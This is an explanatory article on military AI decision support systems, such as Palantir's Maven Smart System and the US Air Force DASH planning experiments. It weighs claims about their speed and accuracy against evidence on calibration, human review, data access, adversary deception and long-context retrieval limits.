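# AI systems that reason over more information than human analyst teams and act on their own in military decisions

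## How intelligence and command staffs turn information into action

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, identify possible targets, plan missions and draft orders, work that large groups of officers and analysts used to do by hand. Most of this software prepares decisions that people then make, but some can also complete steps without human approval. A system that works faster than a human staff may still make worse decisions, and one that makes better decisions on average may still be unsafe to use without supervision. Judging these systems requires some understanding of what the staff does.

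### From a sighting to a strike

Suppose an enemy unit has a truck-mounted missile launcher. Its crew hides it under a bridge, drives it into the open for twenty minutes to fire, and drives off again. An American-style headquarters trying to destroy the launcher before it fires again would work roughly as follows.

A collection manager decides what the drones, satellites and listening posts should monitor. Choosing one target can mean giving up another, because a drone watching a highway cannot also watch a port. Imagery analysts then search the video for vehicles with the length and shape of a launcher, while signals analysts work through intercepted radio traffic. An all-source analyst compares their findings with older reports, such as those showing where a unit has parked its launchers before, and judges whether an object under a bridge is a launcher, a fuel truck or a decoy.

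If that judgement is firm enough, a targeting officer nominates the launcher as a target. The nomination covers what the object is, how precisely the staff knows its position, why destroying it helps the commander's plan, and what else is nearby. Weapons specialists work out which munition would destroy it and how far the blast would reach. A military lawyer checks the proposed strike against the commander's own limits on the use of force and the law of armed conflict, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. A commander with the required authority approves the strike, refuses it or asks for another look. If it is approved, operations officers assign an aircraft or an artillery battery, and its crew attacks. Afterwards analysts check fresh imagery to see what the crew hit, and if it was a decoy, the staff starts the process again.

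When an aircraft delivers the weapon, the target also has to fit a timetable. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes the 72-hour cycle that US air planners use. In the first 12 hours, planners turn the commander's guidance into a written directive. Over the next 24, staffs develop, nominate and rank targets until they have one prioritised list. During a 30-hour stage that overlaps with the ranking, they match targets to weapons, weapons to aircraft, and aircraft to crews, escorts and refuelling tankers. They then spend six hours writing the air tasking order, which lists the missions for a 24-hour period. After aircraft fly those missions, staffs assess the results and use that assessment to help draw up the next target list.

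Even when all of this works, three or four days pass between the commander's guidance and the strike. The launcher will be gone by then, so it would be handled through dynamic targeting, a separate process for targets that nobody planned for. That process has limited capacity because planners keep only a few aircraft on alert for it. Neither process suits a commander who suddenly wants several dozen known targets hit tomorrow. One of the CSET paper's authors watched this exasperate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The 72-hour timetable goes back to the Vietnam War, and it has survived because the planning is complicated and the tools are poor.

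### The decision cycle, and why staffs are large

The best-known general model of this work is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In the launcher case, the drones and listening posts observe. The analysts orient by combining the new information with what they already know and deciding what it means. The commander decides, the crew acts, and the new imagery starts the loop again. Military writers who follow Boyd stress completing the loop faster than the enemy, so that the enemy keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

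But speed helps only if the staff interprets the situation correctly. If it mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, deciding in four minutes instead of four hours leads it to strike the wrong target sooner.

Staffs are large partly because one person can't watch six video feeds and read a day's intercepts. The work also needs specialists, since an analyst who can tell a launcher from a crane by its shadow probably knows little about blast radius or the law of proportionality. A large staff also lets people check each other's work. An officer who reads 400 pages for the commander may notice that page 212 contradicts the summary. The lawyer's review is also a check, but unlike the officer, the lawyer has standing to tell a commander that a strike would be illegal.

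These checks often fail. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In both cases, the forces responsible had large staffs and established procedures. Some of the danger is clerical. US staffs have recently built the air target list largely in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, so different headquarters end up with different versions, and confusing them can kill civilians or friendly troops. There is therefore a case for better software on grounds of safety as well as speed. But a programme that replaces the people who read the information may also remove their checks, which somebody must then deliberately restore.

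### What an AI decision support system does

An AI decision support system is software that gathers data from many sources, interprets it, and proposes or prepares actions for a person to decide on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no single clear definition in the literature, so they describe such systems by six functions, all of which a system must perform to qualify. The launcher examples in the table are illustrations.

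| Function | What the software does | In the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Pulls in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, supply data, orders and even social media, and keeps one knowledge base current | Drone video, radio intercepts and last month's sightings appear on one map |
| Generate | Produces information that fits one user's job | The targeting officer gets a ranked list of possible launchers |
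| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | The night shift makes a screen with only the roads near the last firing point |
| Automate | Carries out many of the steps that follow a decision | Once the commander approves, the software formats the fire order and sends it |
| Share | Passes information to other authorised users, filtered by secrecy level and need to know | An allied headquarters gets the position but not the source |
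| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | The coordinates reach the artillery's own computers without anyone retyping them |

Automating and interfacing matter more for autonomy than ingesting and generating do, because they change what happens after someone approves an action, not just what the staff knows. The US Army, for example, already has software that sends target data and fire orders to artillery units once a human approves a target. The link doesn't technically require that approval, which designers put into the workflow and could remove.

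A decision support system can read more than a staff can, but only if the material reaches it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined two possible new uses, ammunition resupply and the air tasking cycle, and concluded that the main obstacle was access to data and that software development was a lesser problem. Much of what a planner needs is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep for themselves. Some of the data is also poor, and processing it faster won't correct it. The Army's routine reports on ammunition stocks, for example, have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

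### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the software company Palantir develops. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) started in April 2017 with the modest aim of applying machine learning to drone video. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Analysts were watching surveillance footage for up to 16 hours a day, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief and a former head of the project, said in a demonstration that "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

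The current Maven system takes in far more than video. According to Palantir's public demonstrations, it draws on more than 150 data sources, including satellite imagery, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. No staff could read that much, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those pages were relevant to a decision or how often the software misinterpreted them.

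Maven produces a map and a set of proposals. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas that troops must not strike. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft or battery should attack which target, and with what munition. In his demonstration, Stanley turned an object on the map into a formal detection with three mouse clicks and moved it into a workflow. He then compared several courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what and when, and picked one to carry out. Before Maven, the same steps ran through eight or nine separate systems.

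Maven spread slowly at first and then very quickly. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, first tested it in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting, where 20 people reportedly did work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. By early 2026 all eleven US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, had licences. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, March 2026) reported the same and described the system as already in use in all of them.

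The 2026 war with Iran sped up the adoption of Maven again. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January and more than 100,000 by September. At the same conference Stanley, who heads the office that promotes the software, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure counts strikes and doesn't show how many of the targets the staff had identified correctly. From 1 October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves.

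Foreign buyers have followed. NATO acquired a version in March 2025. Poland has signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million, according to The Insider's *Польша купит у Palantir ИИ-систему для анализа данных с поля боя*, a Russian-language article relaying Bloomberg's reporting.

Maven has probably become a permanent programme, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make it a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. An earlier Maven programme, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had already gained that status in 2023, according to a Palantir press release, and this has added to the confusion. A week before the deadline, Harper mentioned the change only as something Feinberg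 had ordered. In October, *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ: PLTR) Maven Smart System Status* (Prior, 2026) reported that the department had made the designation, but it is an item for investors and cites no date or official document. Vincent, writing about the Marine Corps twelve days later, did not mention the status.

On 13 November 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon office that supports Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Marine Corps guidance on the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the old one, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, so the new name is not evidence that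 any of the office's software outperforms people.

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which cites Reuters. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders), a former senior defence official argued that software that generates targets for people to review is fundamentally different from a platform that the military uses to command strikes. The official said permanent status could in theory move Maven from the first use to the second.

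Other states have their own systems, though less is publicly known about them. Ukraine uses Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared map. Israel has used Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks individuals as suspected militants. China is experimenting with decision support at the tactical and strategic levels.

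### Agents, and where the human stands

The decision support systems described so far wait for a user, whereas an AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as databases, code and messages. An agent told to find the launcher might search the image archive, write a short program to compare tyre tracks, ask for another drone pass, draft the target nomination and send it to the lawyer. A person sets the goal, but the model chooses the steps, perhaps without anyone looking at most of them.

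An autonomous action here is one that a system starts and completes without a person approving that particular action. Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the action. These phrases fit single actions better than whole systems, because the same agent could search the archive unsupervised, redirect a drone while an operator watches, and still need a commander's signature before using a weapon.

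Weapons that act by themselves are much older than current AI models. In the 1980s the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft on their own once operators had switched them to automatic mode. Those systems had a narrow job and followed rules that experts had written.

Keeping a human in the loop requires only that a person approve the decision. It sets no minimum for how long they review it or what information they see. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools can cut processes that take hours or even days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but once preparation takes seconds, the officer's review becomes the slowest remaining step.

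## What "superhuman" means for a decision

An officer whose review is the slowest step in a process will come under pressure to approve faster or step aside. Whether the officer should do so depends on how good the software's proposals are, but people who call a system "superhuman" often mean only that it is fast.

A system can be "superhuman" at making decisions in at least four ways. It may handle more data than people can, as Maven does with its millions of pages a day. It may answer faster. It may choose better plans, which succeed more often or do less harm when they fail. Or it may give better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that they more closely match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated system marks a hundred vehicles as "70% likely to be a launcher", about seventy of them should be launchers.

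A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose drones photograph 2,000 vehicles overnight on roads where an enemy hides missile launchers, and a team of analysts and a computer program both search the images. The numbers here are invented.

| | Analysts | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 200 | 2,000 |
| Time taken | 6 hours | 4 minutes |
| Vehicles reported as launchers | 3 | 10 |
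| Actual launchers among them | 2 | 6 |
| Confidence stated for each | 65% | 90% |

The program covered more images, finished sooner and found three times as many launchers. But the vehicles it rated 90% likely to be launchers should have been rated 60%. A commander who had authorised strikes on anything rated above 85% would have hit all ten vehicles, including four that were fuel trucks or buses. Given the analysts' lower figure, the same commander would have sent another drone first. If the program's percentages had been accurate, its list would have been more useful than the analysts', because the staff could have used it to decide where to send the drones.

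Good calibration isn't enough by itself either. If 20 of the 2,000 vehicles are launchers, a program that gives every image a 1% chance of showing a launcher is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the launchers from the other vehicles.

It also matters which humans the system beats. A team is harder to beat than one analyst at the end of a 16-hour shift, because its members check each other's work and their errors partly cancel out when they pool their estimates. A team with ordinary software (a shared map, a searchable archive, a program that checks whether an aircraft has enough fuel for a mission) is harder still. A defence ministry deciding whether to buy an AI system should compare it with a team that has such software. Otherwise it may pay for AI when most of the benefit came from putting the data in one searchable place.

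### People against planning software

The strongest public evidence that software can choose better options, as well as produce them faster, comes from a US Air Force experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH-3). Six companies and one team of military programmers built tools that generate courses of action, and the Air Force compared the results with the work of American, Canadian and British personnel. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes others as more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel or investigating an odd electromagnetic signal.

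*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account of an experiment, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools were up to 90% faster, and for the best of them 97% of the options were viable and valid. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that led the experiment, said the tools needed less than a minute. That would be a cut of about 95% from 19 minutes, so the two speed figures probably don't measure quite the same thing.

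The comparison is between a typical human result and the best of several tools, which favors the software. Suppose each of six tools had produced 34 plans, and each had a true success rate of 90%. Any one tool would get 33 or more right (97%) about one time in eight, but the best of the six would do so more than half the time. Henley doesn't report how many plans lie behind the percentages, how the other tools scored, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. Even 90% would be far above 48%, though, so this kind of luck could explain only a small part of the gap.

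The caveats that Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense matter more. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them one hour, under pressure, to solve problems that involved several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators, who served as the human baseline, also lacked their usual software, command networks and performance data. The networks and data are classified, and certifying new software to run on them can take months, so the organisers substituted unclassified approximations.

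The operators and the tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the operators often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages for its algorithm. Some of the tool's lead may therefore come from careful preparation and perfect recall. An experimenter could measure how much by giving the operators a searchable version of the same tables.

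Because the experiment involved unfamiliar problems, time pressure and junior staff, 48% is a poor estimate of what experienced planners achieve on work they know. These conditions don't make the experiment unfair, since a real war would bring them too.

A viable plan may also be mediocre. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators a starting point. The share of viable options also doesn't show how often a commander ends up with a workable plan. If a staff offers three options and each independently has a 48% chance of being viable, there is an 86% chance that at least one is. The commander then has to recognise a viable option, and the percentages don't measure that skill for either side.

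Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. If software performed all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, only about two in three plans would have no errors. Later steps might correct some earlier errors, but they could also build on them.

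### The subtle errors of DASH-2

Two months earlier, AI tools in DASH-2 had a narrower job called "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, said the software had produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that some of the software's plans would not have worked.

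The errors were subtle. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. That is harder to notice than a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, because an officer has to know how the weapon finds its target and then check the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggested at the same conference that the service keep its uses of AI narrow enough for operators to know roughly what a correct answer looks like. DASH-3 did nearly the opposite by giving operators unfamiliar problems. Software could help them most with those problems, but they were also badly placed to catch its mistakes.

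The official account of DASH-2 is more favorable. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", and in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This account and Claude's remarks can both be true if the people made about as many errors as the software did.

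Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, about 90 plans per problem wouldn't work, and no officer could check the whole list. But the tools ranked their recommendations, so a battle manager would probably read only the first few, and the error rate for the whole list doesn't show whether those few were sound.

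Even the speed advantage depends on what one counts. The software took eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, so the software was 120 times faster. It also produced more plans, so Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold advantage per plan. Ohlund put the advantage at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He may have included the time people spent reading the recommendations and choosing one, which is closer to what a commander would experience.

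The rise from 70% in July to 97% in September doesn't by itself show progress, because the tools in DASH-3 had a different task and 97% was the score of the best one. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields manually. A tool could therefore have scored 97% even if it proposed an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

The first trial, in April 2025, had the most useful baseline. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then similar scenarios with new prototypes. With the prototypes, average decision time fell to one-seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with human ones (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The round with existing tools came first, so practice may account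 for some of the improvement.

The same doubt applies to the larger trial the Air Force held in May 2026, which linked three planning functions into one process. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment, and that with the tool it could complete five or six. By then the team had also gained a week's experience. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* explains that the operators also worked as expert evaluators and gave the developers continual feedback. They were therefore judging tools they had helped to shape. Ohlund reported faster decisions but said the data was still being analyzed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

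In July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force's research laboratory, said the experiment's workload data supported the idea that air and space operators face the same kind of decisions (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A lighter workload could help operators think, but it doesn't show whether they chose well.

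In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026), Frost had earlier predicted that people and machines together would outperform either alone. The headline figures from DASH-3 don't test this prediction, because they compare human plans with machine plans. An operator could improve on the software by turning an "80% solution" into a complete one, or do worse than the software alone by rejecting a sound plan for a familiar but worse one.

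### Twenty people for two thousand

Advocates of military AI often cite the Army corps whose 20 Maven users in 2022 did the targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit the staffing figures to a 2024 analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and their own institution, CSET. So CSET's 2026 paper repeats the figures without independently confirming them.

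The analysis counted the people needed to carry out the targeting cycle. A hundredfold fall in that number is a large gain in productivity if both staffs did the same work to the same standard. The headcount doesn't show how many targets each staff misidentified or whether the targets they chose helped win the campaign.

The baseline also dates from 2003. Computers, networks and digital maps had all improved by 2022, so a staff with good conventional software would have needed fewer people even without AI. Nobody knows how many fewer, so nobody can say how much of the saving came from AI. The comparison also depends on the kind of target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the Army's targeting cycle, which deals with artillery and missiles, is considerably simpler than the one for aircraft. A fair test would give both staffs the same mix of targets and weapons.

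Higher productivity can even increase the number of mistakes. A staff that misidentifies 5% of its targets makes five errors when it handles 100 targets and 50 when software lets it handle 1,000, with fewer colleagues available to notice them. But a commander could assign the people freed by the software to checking. A headquarters with 20 people preparing targets and 180 checking them would still have a tenth of the staff used in 2003.

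### Forecasters against AI models

The published DASH results measure speed, quantity and viability, but not calibration. An older Air Force trial shows why calibration matters. Major General Daniel Simpson described a target-recognition program that performed well in ideal conditions and failed in a new setting, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. Defense One, covering the same remarks in December 2021, reported that the program estimated its success rate at about 90%, when the true rate was nearer 25%. An accurate estimate would have shown users that something was wrong.

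Entrants in forecasting contests give probabilities for questions that nobody can answer yet, so a model can't have memorised the results. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that puts the same questions, some about armed conflict, to AI models, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The contest uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the first human comparison, superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model 0.122.

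In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published an update with scores adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was equally confident about every question would be right about 91% of the time with the superforecasters' score and about 89% with the model's. The institute's trend line projected that AI models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028, so the gap may already have closed.

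The forecasting platform Metaculus found a clearer human lead in its own contest for automated forecasters, or bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots averaged about −20 against a team of ten professionals, where zero means equal performance. On a yes-or-no question, that score means the bots gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bots had averaged −8.9 two quarters earlier, so they were not steadily closing the gap, at least up to mid-2025.

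Both contests set a demanding baseline because the organisers combined the forecasts of several skilled people. A model could lose to the group and still beat most of its members, and certainly most officers who have never had their predictions scored. But the contests use questions that the organisers can later settle from public information. A staff officer estimating whether a launcher is under a bridge may have only three blurred images and an intercepted message that the enemy meant to be heard, and may never learn the answer.

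### An opponent who adapts

The forecasters' questions are also convenient because almost nobody changes the outcome to prove a particular forecaster wrong, whereas an enemy at war has every reason to do so. The DASH scores are for plans that no real enemy had tried to defeat.

In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, warns against relying too heavily on numbers, citing the "body count" that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used in Vietnam. American officers could report more and more enemy dead without coming any closer to winning. A percentage of viable plans could mislead in a similar way, since a staff may produce many plans that look sound on paper but lose because the enemy has anticipated them all.

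In the launcher example, the program reported ten vehicles, of which six were launchers. Suppose that after losing a few launchers, the enemy works out what the program looks for and builds twenty plywood decoys with the right length and shadow. The same program now reports thirty vehicles, just as quickly and still with 90% beside each. Only six are launchers, so its accuracy has fallen from 60% to 20%.

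People fall for decoys too, and a staff that can make a new plan in a minute may recover from a deception sooner than one that needs 19 minutes, but only once it notices the deception. An analyst who knows that the enemy has about a dozen launchers would be suspicious of a list of thirty. The program could make the same check only if somebody had given it the enemy's launcher count and built it to compare the list with that count.

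## Combining more information than a team can read

The intelligence archive probably contains an estimate of the enemy's launcher count that would have exposed the plywood decoys. It may be in a two-year-old study of missile brigades that nobody on the night shift has opened. Armed forces buy AI partly to connect studies like this to new images.

To combine more information than a team can read, software has to get access to the data, work out which records describe the same object, find those relevant to the question, weigh them, and report a conclusion with its sources. Even if it weighs the evidence carefully, it can reach the wrong conclusion if it never received the decisive report. It can also go wrong with a complete archive if it counts one rumour as five separate reports.

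### Getting access

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider data access a bigger obstacle than software. In their example, a target needs four long-range missiles. The planning software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. But it can't check whether the pilots are qualified to fire them, because the squadron doesn't share that information, so somebody has to ask. Parcel companies can solve similar scheduling problems every day because they keep one current record of their vehicles, warehouses and workers. The Air Force has no equivalent record of its aircraft, crews and weapons.

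The obstacle is mainly bureaucratic. Units that have looked after their own data for years worry that outsiders will misunderstand it or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable, but want the units to help bring the data in rather than withhold it. The Pentagon has long asked for this, and the fact that it keeps issuing new orders suggests that the earlier ones did not work. A defence review called for common data standards twenty years ago, a deputy secretary issued new guidance in 2021, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to keep catalogues of its data.

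The finding about access mostly concerns data on a military's own forces, such as ammunition stocks, trucks and pilot qualifications. The same paper says the Pentagon has made significant progress in sharing intelligence and surveillance data. Access to intelligence can still fail, sometimes because an agency deliberately holds back a report whose wording would identify the informant. Users need to know that the software is then working from an incomplete file.

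### Matching reports to objects

Suppose a drone films a truck at 02:10. Ten minutes later a listening post locates a radio transmitter three kilometres away, and an informant mentions a launcher "near the mill". These reports could describe one, two or three vehicles. A truck driving at 30 km/h covers five kilometres in ten minutes, so the drone and the listening post may have found the same one. Matching programs score how well the times, places and descriptions in each pair of reports fit, and link the pairs that score high enough. A set of 10,000 reports contains about 50 million pairs, far more than any staff could compare.

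A correct match can give a better position than either sensor alone. The standard method gives each measurement a weight of one divided by the square of its typical error:

combined position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two measured positions, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. If the drone's typical error is 10 metres and the radar's is 30, the drone's measurement gets nine times the weight, and the combined error is about 9.5 metres. The gain is small because the radar is much less accurate. Two drones with independent errors of 10 metres each would reduce the error to about 7 metres.

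If the program matches measurements of two different trucks, the same formula gives a point between them, where there may be a house. It also gives that point a smaller estimated error than either measurement had, so the wrong location appears more precise. The opposite mistake, treating one truck as two, adds an enemy vehicle that doesn't exist.

Records of buildings can become outdated even though buildings don't move. If someone fences off half of a military compound and opens a school there, the database needs two records instead of one. Until someone adds the second, the software will attach every report about the school to the military site.

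### Finding the right pages

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads text in fragments called tokens. A model that accepts a million tokens at a time can take in roughly 1,500 pages, so it would need about 4,000 separate passes to read Maven's 6 million pages a day. In practice, a search program selects a small number of passages for the model to read, so the model can't take into account any page the search misses.

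Older search programs look for matching words, while newer ones convert each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for missile launchers can then find a report of "a long vehicle under a tarpaulin", even though the two share no important words.

Language models can also work with ordinary prose at scale. They can translate an intercepted message, extract the time and place from an informant's rambling account, point out that two reports disagree, and suggest what to search for next. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think good data management and narrow AI applications can solve their two planning problems, and they warn against building one massive language-model agent that is likely to make things up.

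Language models have persistently struggled with long inputs. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models by hiding a single fact in a long text and asking a question that shared no key words with it. For example, the text might say that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model would have to say which character had been to Dresden, where the opera house stands. With 32,000 tokens of text, or about 50 pages, 11 of the models scored less than half what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

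*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, describes similar tests on 18 models. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks, and passages that resembled the answer but were not the answer reduced reliability further. Intelligence archives are full of such passages. A search for a truck under a bridge tonight will also return reports of the same truck last month and of a different truck under the same bridge.

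Newer models perform much better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model scored 76% on a test in which a model must find the right one of eight very similar items in about a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the developer's own figures, and models released since then may have closed much of the remaining gap. A staff buying such a system should run the test on its own archive, because results from other texts may not carry over.

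Finding a passage is also easier than deciding whether to believe it. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, gave models sets of documents that mixed valid answers with misinformation and irrelevant text. Llama 3.3, a mid-sized model from Meta, got the answers exactly right at most about 33% of the time. A stronger model would probably do better, but if one report calls a building a barracks and another calls it a school, the text alone often isn't enough to tell which is right. It helps to know who saw the building and when.

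### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a new report with what the staff already believed. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose 1% of the vehicles on a road are launchers, so the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. If a certain heat pattern appears on 80% of launchers and 8% of other vehicles, the likelihood ratio is 10. Seeing the pattern on a vehicle multiplies the odds by 10, raising them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

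Now suppose there are three reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Everything depends on how they are related.

| Where the reports come from | Total multiplier | Odds | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three repeat one source | 10 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| They partly overlap, so each later report is worth only a factor of 2 | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 | 40 to 99 | 29% |
| All three are independent | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

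Reports are independent if, once you know whether the vehicle is a launcher, learning that one report is wrong tells you nothing about whether the others are wrong. Reports from three cameras in the same fog are not independent, and neither are reports from three image programs trained on the same photographs. In general, each report's multiplier should reflect how much the report adds to those the staff already has, so an exact copy, which adds nothing, has a multiplier of 1.

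German intelligence made a serious mistake of this kind in the Second World War. By 1944 the double agent Juan Pujol García, whom the British called Garbo, was sending the Germans reports from 27 sub-agents, all of whom he and his British handlers had made up. If a German officer found that several of these agents agreed, their agreement showed only that Garbo's team had kept its stories consistent.

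AI can make one source look like several even when no spy is involved. Suppose a language model summarises an informant's report and someone saves the summary in the archive. Another model uses the summary in a daily briefing. A third then finds the report, the summary and the briefing, and counts them as three documents in agreement. To prevent this, the software has to record where each claim came from and keep that record attached through every summary.

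The likelihood ratios are also estimates, and errors in them multiply. If the true ratio for each of the three independent reports were 5 instead of 10, the probability would be 56% instead of 91%. So ordinary errors can lead a system that multiplies many rough estimates to report near certainty.

A conclusion should therefore come with its reasoning. A useful report on the launcher might put the probability at 29%, list the heat image and the two informants, give the date of each, and add that the informants probably spoke to the same villager. An officer who knows that the informants belong to different networks could then correct the estimate. A directive already requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from assumptions. A display that shows only "91%" doesn't meet that standard. A list of citations isn't enough either, because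 language models sometimes cite a real document that doesn't support the claim, and busy people often don't open the document to check.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The 1% in the launcher example is the base rate, or how common launchers are before anyone looks at the evidence. The base rate is often much lower in wide searches, and when it is, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms.

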